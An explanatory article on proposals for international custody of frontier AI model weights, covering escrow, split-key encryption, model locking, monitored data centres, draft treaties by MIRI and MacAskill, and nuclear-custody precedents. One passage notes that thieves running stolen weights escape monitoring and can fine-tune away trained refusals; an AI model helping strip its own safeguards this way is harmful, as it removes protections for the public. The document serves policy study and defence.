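# International Custody of Frontier AI Model Weights

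## What model weights are and what it would mean to put them in custody

International custody of AI model weights is the idea that a body answering to several states, rather than to one company or government, should hold the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file. Anyone who has that file and enough computer hardware can run or alter the model. No such custodian appears to exist. Researchers have proposed the idea, but the evidence on whether it would work comes mostly from computer security, cryptography, and earlier schemes in which states agreed to guard something together.

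### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Before training, they are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly compare the model's predictions with real text, work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in this way. The architecture, which is the plan for how many layers there are and how they connect, is a separate and much smaller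 piece of information.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, partly so that they don't lose their work in a crash. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the released model, and one from before the final safety training may be more likely to help with something dangerous. A company that agrees to hand over "the model" therefore has to specify which of these files it means.

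Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It needs specialised chips, though far fewer than training does. RAND gave a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model of its day (one at or near the highest general capability at the time), and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. Both figures are old, but the developer still pays for training once, and each later use still costs very little.

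### What a thief gains

Theft of ordinary commercial software, such as a spreadsheet program, mostly costs the owner sales, because the pirated copy does what the paid one does. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of building the model and can also use it without being bound by the maker's rules.

Matching a frontier model without stealing it is expensive, because it requires training data, computing power and a good deal of unpublished technique. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and concludes that a state-backed rival spending much less would not be credible. The money the two companies raised pays for much besides training. A thief with the weights needs only inference hardware and the architecture, and RAND notes that the thief might infer the architecture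 from the structure of the weights.

A company that serves its model over the internet can watch what users ask, refuse requests and close accounts. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that these controls stop working once the weights are stolen. The thief runs the model on separate machines, where the company cannot monitor it, and can use fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, to remove its trained refusals. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes supporting research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In that research, a limited computing budget was enough to improve the models and turn them towards biological or cyber harm.

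RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Stolen weights lose their advantage as open-weight models catch up, which limits both what a thief gains and what a custodian could protect. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, as Hedlin reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). If that gap holds, someone who steals a closed model for hacking gains a several-month head start over someone who waits for an equivalent open-weight model.

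The other limit of custody is that it doesn't cover know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can gather onto a few guarded servers, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. So even if a custodian locked up every copy of a model, the company's staff could still train another, more cheaply than the first time.

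### How big the object is

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its official description (*Kimi K3*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives.

The actual file is smaller still. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot publishes the weights in a format that uses only four bits for most of them. At half a byte per weight, the total would be 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model presumably keep a higher precision, which would account for the rest. The file takes about twenty minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit connection.

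Running a model of this size is harder than storing it. Even in four-bit form, it needs well over a terabyte of working memory, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. That is too much for a laptop, but a company with its own servers could run it.

Most closed developers do not publish the size of their models' weights. RAND relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights ran to terabytes, and it argued that this size helps defenders because a very large file is easier to notice when someone is stealing it. That is a fair point about theft, but it does not help when the owner of the weights makes the extra copy.

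### Why weights are unlike plutonium

Nuclear comparisons are common in this debate. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). But the comparison fails in an important way for custody, because a kilogram of plutonium in an international store, unlike a set of model weights, can't also be somewhere else. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium, compare the weight with the records, and learn something about how much the depositing state still has. To get more, the state has to make it in large plants.

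Weights can be copied exactly, at almost no cost, and the original looks the same afterwards. A server may keep a log of the copying, but whoever runs the server also controls the log. An inspector who finds the right file in the vault learns that one copy exists, but not how many others do. Mistakes also can't be undone. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights that have left the developer's control.

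For a similar reason, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency unlikely. He argues that the spread of the technology is too hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This may be too pessimistic, because the chips that run the weights are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres for this reason. Chips resemble fissile material more than anything else in AI does, and a custodian of weights would probably have to rely on chip controls to learn whether anyone was running a copy it did not hold.

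### Four things "custody" can mean

In escrow, a developer deposits a copy of the weights with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. Escrow can preserve a model or make it available for inspection, but it cannot stop the developer from using the model, because the developer may keep its own copy.

Sole custody goes much further, because the custodian holds the only usable copy and the developer has to ask permission to run its own model. The arrangement works only if every other copy is destroyed.

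Under split custody, no single party can use the stored weights. Typically, the weights are encrypted and several governments each hold a share of the key. Unlocking them requires a quorum, such as five of seven governments.

A jointly run facility is a guarded site that several states staff and monitor together. The weights stay inside, and the model runs there. Users send in questions and get answers.

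These arrangements overlap. A joint facility might hold escrow copies or sole copies, and its keys might or might not be split. The difference between escrow and sole custody matters most in judging a proposal, because only sole custody takes the weights away from the depositor.

The word "custody" also has a commercial use. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing, released a standard named the Weight Custody Manifest. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine supplies cryptographic proof that it meets the developer's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that this is needed because a developer has no technical means of enforcing a contract about its weights once they leave its own data centre. OPAQUE's standard protects one company against its customers, whereas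 international custody would have to protect states against each other, and the host of the machines might well be one of the states under suspicion.

### Why anyone would want it

If the leading AI powers agreed to a pause, or to a ban on using models above some level of capability, the strongest existing models would still exist. A party that secretly kept one running, or stole one, would get its benefits while the others went without. Each party can foresee this, so each has a reason not to comply.

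Scher and Thiergart worry that some parties may see an advantage in breaking an agreement on AI, so governments will want ways to check on each other that do not rely on goodwill. Many rules would require monitoring inference, which they call difficult because the monitors have to know about all of it. A single unknown copy of the weights running on unknown hardware would make the monitoring ineffective. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. If guards from several countries controlled access to it, the arrangement would be close to an international custodian.

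Their report also assumes strong political will for cooperation, and it says the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research before they can be used. It adds that international arrangements might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls on chips and very good security preserved an American lead, because the United States could then govern frontier AI through domestic law.

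Besides fear of cheating, another motive for custody is that governments outside the United States and China worry about losing access to models their economies depend on. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all users. A body designed to keep models available would be rather different from one designed to keep them locked up.

### Who holds frontier weights in December 2026

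American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the strongest closed models, and customers use them through an account without receiving the weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the leading American labs don't publish the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their models' outputs. Closed weights may still spread to more places, as Help Net Security reports growing pressure on developers to install frontier models on infrastructure that customers control, including national clouds.

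A group of mostly Chinese models with public weights comes just behind the closed models. Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index in mid-July 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, and Moonshot released its weights later that month. A custodian can do nothing about these models because, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Chinese policy favours more such releases. President Xi Jinping urged countries in July to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, the day after twenty-nine countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The American government's AI Action Plan also endorses open models.

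Governments talked about AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but no formal proposal by a state for an international custodian of weights turned up in the public accounts of those talks, though one may exist.

The nearest thing to a custody proposal is a statement of 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists no demand that anyone hand over weights. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

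A French-led appeal followed on 9 November, with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI taking part. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the appeal covers independent assessments, incident reports and ways of interrupting a model, but the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary described the new US-China dialogue as covering warnings about serious incidents and the exchange of testing practices.

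On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit produced a political appeal rather than a treaty, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. President Trump, whose government has jurisdiction over the companies with the most valuable weights to deposit, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

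## Choosing what the custodian is for

A custodian's purpose determines what a depositor has to hand over. Investigators who want to examine a model after an accident need a faithful copy of it, but the developer can keep another. A government that wants to stop a rival from using a model needs control of every copy, or of every machine that could run one. Researchers have published designs for both purposes and several others. None has been built, so the evidence about them is mostly argument, along with some measurements of how fast other developers catch up with the leading models.

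### A sealed copy

In the simplest design, the custodian stores a sealed copy of the weights in escrow and the developer goes on using its own. One possible purpose is to make a promise believable, since a country that stands to lose something valuable has more reason to keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could place resources such as AI chips in escrow to show that it will hold back in AI development.

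The paper finds serious difficulties with the idea. Powerful AI is expected to bring such large economic gains, and possibly military ones, that any politically feasible deposit might do little to change a government's decision. A country with powerful AI might also be able to steal its deposit back.

Weights would make a worse bond than chips. If the custodian destroys a chip, its owner loses it, but a developer that has kept a copy of its model loses nothing when the custodian wipes the deposit. The custodian could threaten to publish the weights instead. Publication would hurt the developer, but it would also give the model to everyone, which most supporters of custody want to prevent.

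A sealed copy works better as evidence. After a serious incident, a developer might alter or delete the model before investigators saw it. With a copy in escrow, investigators could run the exact version that caused the incident. Often the developer would only need to lodge a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could then check that the model the developer gave them was the original. A full copy is needed only if the developer might refuse to produce the model or might no longer have it.

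Escrow could also serve as insurance for countries that depend on a foreign model and fear a cut-off like Anthropic's in June 2026. The custodian would release the weights if the supplier withdrew the service. The supplier's government would have to allow the deposit, and the recipient would need the hardware to run the model.

### Copies for inspectors

A custodian could also open the copies it receives and test them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such testing in a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone works out how to build it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition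 of states that enforced the halt.

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site.

The coalition's technical body may hold some things and only look at others:

- **Weights:** The party doing the training must supply checkpoints whenever the body asks for them, including the final trained model.
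- **Training data:** The body's staff get supervised access to all of it, with a log of who has looked at what and with protections against copying.
- **Training code:** The party must report all of it in advance, and staff may review it at the site or through a secure channel that the body has approved.
- **Equipment:** Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the building.

The body can take the weights but not the data, partly because training data can include medical records, trade secrets and classified material. Another reason is probably that the weights would come from fairly modest models. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the treaty's limit. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, but in general its vault would contain models weaker than those already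 in use.

The draft leaves the details of this monitoring to an annex that does not exist yet, which would presumably have to settle where the body keeps the checkpoints, when it deletes them, and who else can see them. An earlier draft required the international body to keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later draft requires it to share that information with the United States and China so that both can do their own checking. If "information" includes checkpoints, giving them to the body would in effect give them to both governments too.

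More surprisingly, the treaty leaves the strongest existing weights where they are, even though it is meant to stop AI progress for what might be decades. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty forbids large amounts of further training on them, but their owners don't have to hand them over and may keep running them on monitored chips.

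Scher and colleagues could leave existing models with their owners because, in August 2025, they didn't think running those models would do much to bring superintelligence closer. They say that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. Custody of frontier weights would matter most in that situation. By June 2026, The Wire China was describing serious cybersecurity risks from Anthropic's Mythos model. Those risks are much smaller than the ones MIRI has in mind, but they make it harder to assume that existing models are safe to leave with their owners.

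### Encrypted parts in several countries

Countries that build a model together risk one of them taking it for itself. To guard against this, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving each of the main partners an encrypted part of the weights. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the note as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue, and he expects the specifics to be wrong. He includes them because most proposals of this size are too general for anyone to assess whether they could work.

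MacAskill models the new body on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that leaving it out would make China more willing to join later as an ordinary member.

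Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, and companies could buy some of it but would not get votes. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty at the end of the note mentions only the votes, so MacAskill may not have decided whether the founders' agreement is also required.

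Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and distribute the parts among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill proposes this only "if technically feasible".

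Unlocking a model would take two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five partners. Read literally, the rule would also let six of the other eight founders unlock it without the United States. MacAskill doesn't discuss that case, because he is worried about the United States seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI. He wants the encryption and the kill switches to guard against that.

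The encryption would protect a stored model much better than one in use. With ordinary methods, a computer needs the decrypted weights in its memory while it answers questions, and a model with many customers would be answering them day and night. If the founders agreed once to unlock the model, half the machines running it would then be on American soil. This is presumably why the kill switches exist. They would help against a government that took over the buildings, but not against one that had already copied the weights to its own site.

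There is a similar gap during training, when the weights change constantly and the company that MacAskill's project hires would need access to them to do its work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a method called model locking, in which the AI chips themselves would encrypt the weights during training. The custodian, a central or multilateral body, would control the decryption keys and would never need to hold any weights. Researchers could train and test a model on those chips, but they couldn't use it outside authorised sites until the custodian issued a key.

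The paper presents model locking as a way to delay deployment or make it depend on approval. Locking does not prevent misuse inside an authorised site, so the paper recommends combining it with limits on training. Locking also depends heavily on the security of the chips. OPAQUE's commercial standard likewise releases keys only to approved hardware, and Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip. A government that hosts the chips has plenty of time to attempt this extraction.

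### One project that builds and keeps the model

Other proposals would concentrate advanced AI development in a single institution. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such development everywhere else. The consortium would train its own future models, so it would not need depositors for them. It would still need a policy for models that companies had trained before it opened.

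Such plans are often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the appeal of sharing costs but thinks the comparison doesn't hold for security. CERN can include rivals because its research, unlike frontier AI, has no significant military use. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

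He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and got different levels of access. His version for AI is a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and leading companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their security. The US government would probably make the decisions. Allies could object, or leave if they were unhappy enough, but they would not have a formal vote.

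Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely American government one. He puts it first on five of his seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but second to the government project on security and last on feasibility. MacAskill also accepts that involving more countries could make a project harder to secure than if the United States ran it alone. Neither man has measured this, but their judgements suggest that a government mainly worried about theft would do better to guard the weights itself than to internationalise the project.

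The partnership would also have to decide how members use the model. Belfield gives two options. Users everywhere could send their requests to the central site, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and run it for local users. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under the supervision of inspectors.

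Unlike fuel, though, weights are easy to copy. Belfield recognises that someone would have to monitor licensees to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning, but every licence adds another site where that monitoring can fail. If the purpose is to keep track of the weights, central access is better.

### Leaving the weights where they are

The history of nuclear custody is a reason to consider less ambitious designs. Belfield mentions in a footnote that President Eisenhower first suggested an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material. That suggestion led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors mostly check material that stays with its owners.

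The closest counterpart for AI is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a small number of others, and have foreign monitors watch all inference there. Scher and Thiergart find this approach promising, rate its feasibility as medium, and estimate that it needs one to five years of work.

Scher and Thiergart consider the approach straightforward except for its security, which would have to be very good and would probably need continuous monitoring. It would also have to protect against insiders working for the country that operates the data centre, so they suggest that countries collaborate on the security.

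One alternative they mention is to encrypt a model so that only certain chips can decrypt it, but those chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative one is for a monitored data centre to run one small part of the model, such as a single layer, while ordinary data centres run the rest. Nobody could then run the whole model without the monitors knowing. This works only if outsiders would find the missing part very hard to reproduce, but someone who had all the other layers would have a good start on training a replacement.

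Another possibility is to export proof of compliance instead of weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes data centres for training and testing that would have no connection to outside networks and would release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. These might give the amount of computing used in a training run or the number of parameters in a model. If the statements covered nearly all the significant work at a site, they could also show that no forbidden training had happened there.

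The guarantees in the title come from a tamper-resistant secure processor beside each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Even if that works, a data centre with no outside connection can't serve the public, so a developer that wanted customers would need another way to run the model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, from 2025, would change the least. Companies would continue to develop AI, regulated by their own governments, but people and states around the world could buy shares in them. This would spread the profits and whatever influence shareholders have, without giving foreign governments any control over the weights. That might be acceptable to a country that mainly fears missing out on the wealth from AI, but it would not be to one that fears an attack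 by the host state, because shareholders can't stop a government from using a model on its own territory.

### How long a locked-up model matters

Even if a custodian gained control of every copy of a frontier model, countries and companies without access could still train their own. The Wire China reports that open models have consistently been a few months behind the closed frontier. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months, but only for cyber abilities.

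On these figures, locking up a model keeps its abilities out of general circulation for roughly half a year. If bureaucratic delay meant the transfer wasn't complete until three months after the model's release, the custodian would miss between two-fifths and three-quarters of the period in which custody makes a difference.

The real delay may well be longer. The lag comes from a period when closed models were on the market and rivals could learn from their outputs through distillation. Rivals couldn't do this if a custodian kept a model entirely out of use. A model that matches another on tests may also still be worse at real work. Nobody has measured either effect, but they probably don't turn months into decades.

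Catching up also takes less computation each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the halving every eight months mentioned earlier. Matching a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ in a year, 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

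How long custody lasts also depends on who has agreed to pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they suggest that adding China to an agreement may gain more time than any improvement to the vault.

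### Limits on training

A custodian that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation therefore needs a way to stop or slow people who would rebuild it. The proposals do this in two ways.

MIRI's plan is to make everybody stop. Besides the limits on training, its treaty would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared and monitored facility. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue for it because AI improves through both more computation and better methods, so if only one were limited, AI could keep improving through the other. By the formula above, the best legal model in three years under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's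 methods.

Under MacAskill's plan, the project would stay ahead of other AI developers. Members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would have to let it check that the new model could not automate much of AI research. Non-member countries that also limited their training runs would get cheap access to the project's models and a share of its profits, and those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

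The same rate of progress implies roughly how long a lead that would give. If rivals trained with a fixed amount of computing power and the project used *k* times as much, better methods would let the rivals match it in about log(*k*)/log(3) years. That is one year for a run three times larger and about two years for one ten times larger. The actual lead would be shorter because rivals would also add computing power and some of the project's techniques would leak.

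Belfield would get a similar result through the supply of chips. The partnership would have first claim on the most advanced chips and might eventually be the only buyer, so private developers could not compete at the frontier even without a legal ban. This could work well against companies that depend on allied suppliers, but it is less certain to work against China, which is building its own chip industry.

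Of these approaches, MIRI's keeps custody useful the longest but requires by far the most from governments. A lead of one or two years is easier to imagine, and it might be enough to give a project time to test its models before releasing them. It would not support a permanent ban on a particular ability, because the rest of the world would eventually develop it.

### What custody can do without those limits

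Custody still serves some purposes even if nobody restricts training. The clearest is preserving evidence, because a copy of the model that caused an accident is just as informative a year later, when a dozen other models can do the same things. Inspectors' copies of closed models are useful for the same reason. They are unnecessary for open-weight models because, as The Wire China notes, researchers anywhere can already examine those.

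MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during very rapid AI progress. In June 2026, an American executive order directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure in preparation for the spread of abilities like those of Mythos. A custodian that kept such a model from attackers for half a year while letting defenders use it would be worthwhile. It would have to do this again with each new model, so it would need a steady flow of deposits and quick procedures for accepting them.

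The case for guaranteed access is weaker. A country that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one that is a few months behind and run it on its own hardware. Custody would spare it the drop in quality and the cost of switching, but for most countries those benefits may not justify a treaty.

Custody is valuable as protection against a treacherous partner only while the joint project is ahead. A partner that seized the world's best model would gain an advantage over everyone, but it would gain much less once others had caught up. Custody alone can't sustain a lasting ban on an ability or a years-long pause, because any country outside the agreement could end either by training its own model.

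| Design | Purpose | What the custodian holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy | Preserving evidence, or insuring customers against a cut-off | One copy, while the developer keeps another | Places no limit on what the developer does |
| Inspectors' copies | Finding dangerous abilities and new methods in declared training runs | Checkpoints on request, including the final model | Misses undeclared runs, and every copy needs guarding |
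| Encrypted parts in several countries | Stopping one partner from seizing a joint model | A part of the encrypted weights in each founding country | The host state may reach the weights while the model runs |
| Model locking | Delaying deployment or making it depend on approval | Decryption keys only | Allows misuse inside authorised sites |
| One joint project | Concentrating frontier development in one institution | All the weights it trains | Outsiders can catch up unless something limits their training |
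| Confinement to the training data centre | Knowing where all inference happens | Nothing, though foreign monitors watch the site | The host state's own insiders may remove a copy |
| Open Global Investment | Spreading profits and some influence | Nothing, since investors own only shares | Gives other states no control over how anyone uses the model |

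## Winning the consent of states and companies

A custodian can hold model weights only if someone hands them over. Governments have twice tried and failed to agree on a similar arrangement for nuclear material. The 1946 talks covered everything a country needed to make a bomb, while the 1978 to 1982 talks covered only surplus plutonium from civilian power programmes. The records of both help explain what a leading state would want before giving up sole control of its strongest models.

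### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and by later American counts it had about nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed giving control of atomic energy to an International Atomic Development Authority. He took much of the plan from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the State Department that spring.

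In his speech, Baruch proposed that the Authority control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissile material, and own what those plants produced. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had explained that a country that seized the plants on its own soil would then gain no decisive advantage, because other countries would have plants too. MacAskill's plan to spread data centres among the founding members of his AI project follows similar reasoning.

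The proposed order of steps favoured the Americans. Baruch wanted the system of control to be working, with punishments agreed for violators, before the United States stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had, and gave the Authority its full knowledge of production. A country asked to give up winning weapons, he said, "must have more than words to reassure it". He left the timing of the stages to be set in the treaty. He also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, a condition that was not in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

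Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. His draft convention banned the making and use of atomic weapons and gave its parties three months to destroy any they had. Each government would then punish violations under its own laws, with no international inspectorate. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to give anything up in those three months.

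The Soviet Union also objected to who would be in charge. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that his country couldn't count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body, and that international ownership of plants would let that majority interfere in the Soviet economy. He was probably right that the Soviet Union would be outvoted. The commission had approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

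A better timetable might not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained details of the American design. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. On 1 August he signed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

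### International plutonium storage

States faced much smaller demands in the later talks. Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium, and in the 1970s several countries planned to extract it from used fuel and burn it in a new generation of reactors. They began extracting it before those reactors were ready, so stocks built up. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor, and other governments worried about who might do so next.

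The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had a power on paper that seemed to fit. Article XII.A.5 of its Statute, which states approved in 1956, lets the agency prevent stockpiling by requiring countries under its safeguards to deposit plutonium beyond what they need for research or for reactors they have or are building. But at the owner's request, the deposit "shall be returned promptly" for peaceful use under continuing safeguards. The agency had never used this power when it convened a group of government experts in December 1978 to work out how it might do so.

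Each part of the article caused trouble. Somebody had to decide how much plutonium was "excess", and countries with ambitious reactor programmes didn't want the agency to question their plans. The hardest question was how an owner would get its plutonium back. Some governments wanted the agency to release it almost automatically once the owner had declared a peaceful use, while others wanted the agency to check that the need was real and to follow the material after its release. The United States, Canada and Australia sold uranium to other governments under contracts that often gave the seller a say over any plutonium made from it, and they didn't want an international store to weaken that right.

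The experts' report of November 1982 set out competing versions of the plutonium storage scheme instead of an agreed one, and no store was set up. In 1997 nine countries with civilian plutonium programmes agreed only to publish figures for their stocks each year. The IAEA later opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan without requiring any state to surrender uranium, because the agency bought the uranium itself.

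A custodian of weights would face the same choice about release. If a depositor can take its model back whenever it names a peaceful purpose, it can do so in a crisis, when other countries would most want the model locked up. If the custodian can refuse, the depositor has to trust it with an asset that may be important to the depositor's economy and defence. The plutonium talks broke down over this even though the material was surplus and its owners didn't need it yet. Frontier weights are in use every day, so their owners would presumably demand even easier terms for release.

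The problem is milder for escrow, because a developer that keeps its own copy hardly cares how fast the custodian returns the other one. It worries instead that the custodian will release the escrowed copy to somebody else.

### What might persuade a leading state

States have shared sensitive technology when the leading state kept most of the control. Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as his model, began in 1964, when the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. Other members got cheap access to satellite links and a share of the profits. The United States held most of the votes at first, launched the satellites, and remained free to build separate military ones. It gave up little by joining, and membership helped to establish American technology as the world's standard.

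In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes a similar offer for AI. He thinks an international project has to be in American interests and has to look that way to Americans. The United States would keep a majority of the votes, share the costs, and get first claim on chips from allied factories. Because he asks so little of the country, he thinks the threats to deter refusal might not need to be very credible.

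He suggests that other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, to gain bargaining power. They have reason to want such a project because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and might, at worst, lose all power over their own affairs.

MacAskill considers two states of mind among American leaders. In one, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In the other, they take seriously an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement so much that, for example, the efficiency of AI methods rises a hundred-thousandfold within a year. He thinks the project is more likely to happen if leaders hold the second view but that the first is more likely to prevail. His inducements and threats differ a good deal in how much they depend on this:

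| Inducement or threat | How far it depends on leaders expecting an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Sharing the cost of training | Very little. It counts for relatively more if they don't expect one. |
| Securing chips and expanding chip factories | Little. A large AI industry needs chips in either case. |
| Attracting researchers who would distrust a purely American project | Partly. Their distrust grows with the power they expect AI to have. |
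| Limiting the power of any one government or leader | Mostly. Few leaders would accept limits on themselves to guard against an ordinary technology. |
| Closing foreign markets to American AI | Little. Governments already use trade restrictions in lesser disputes. |
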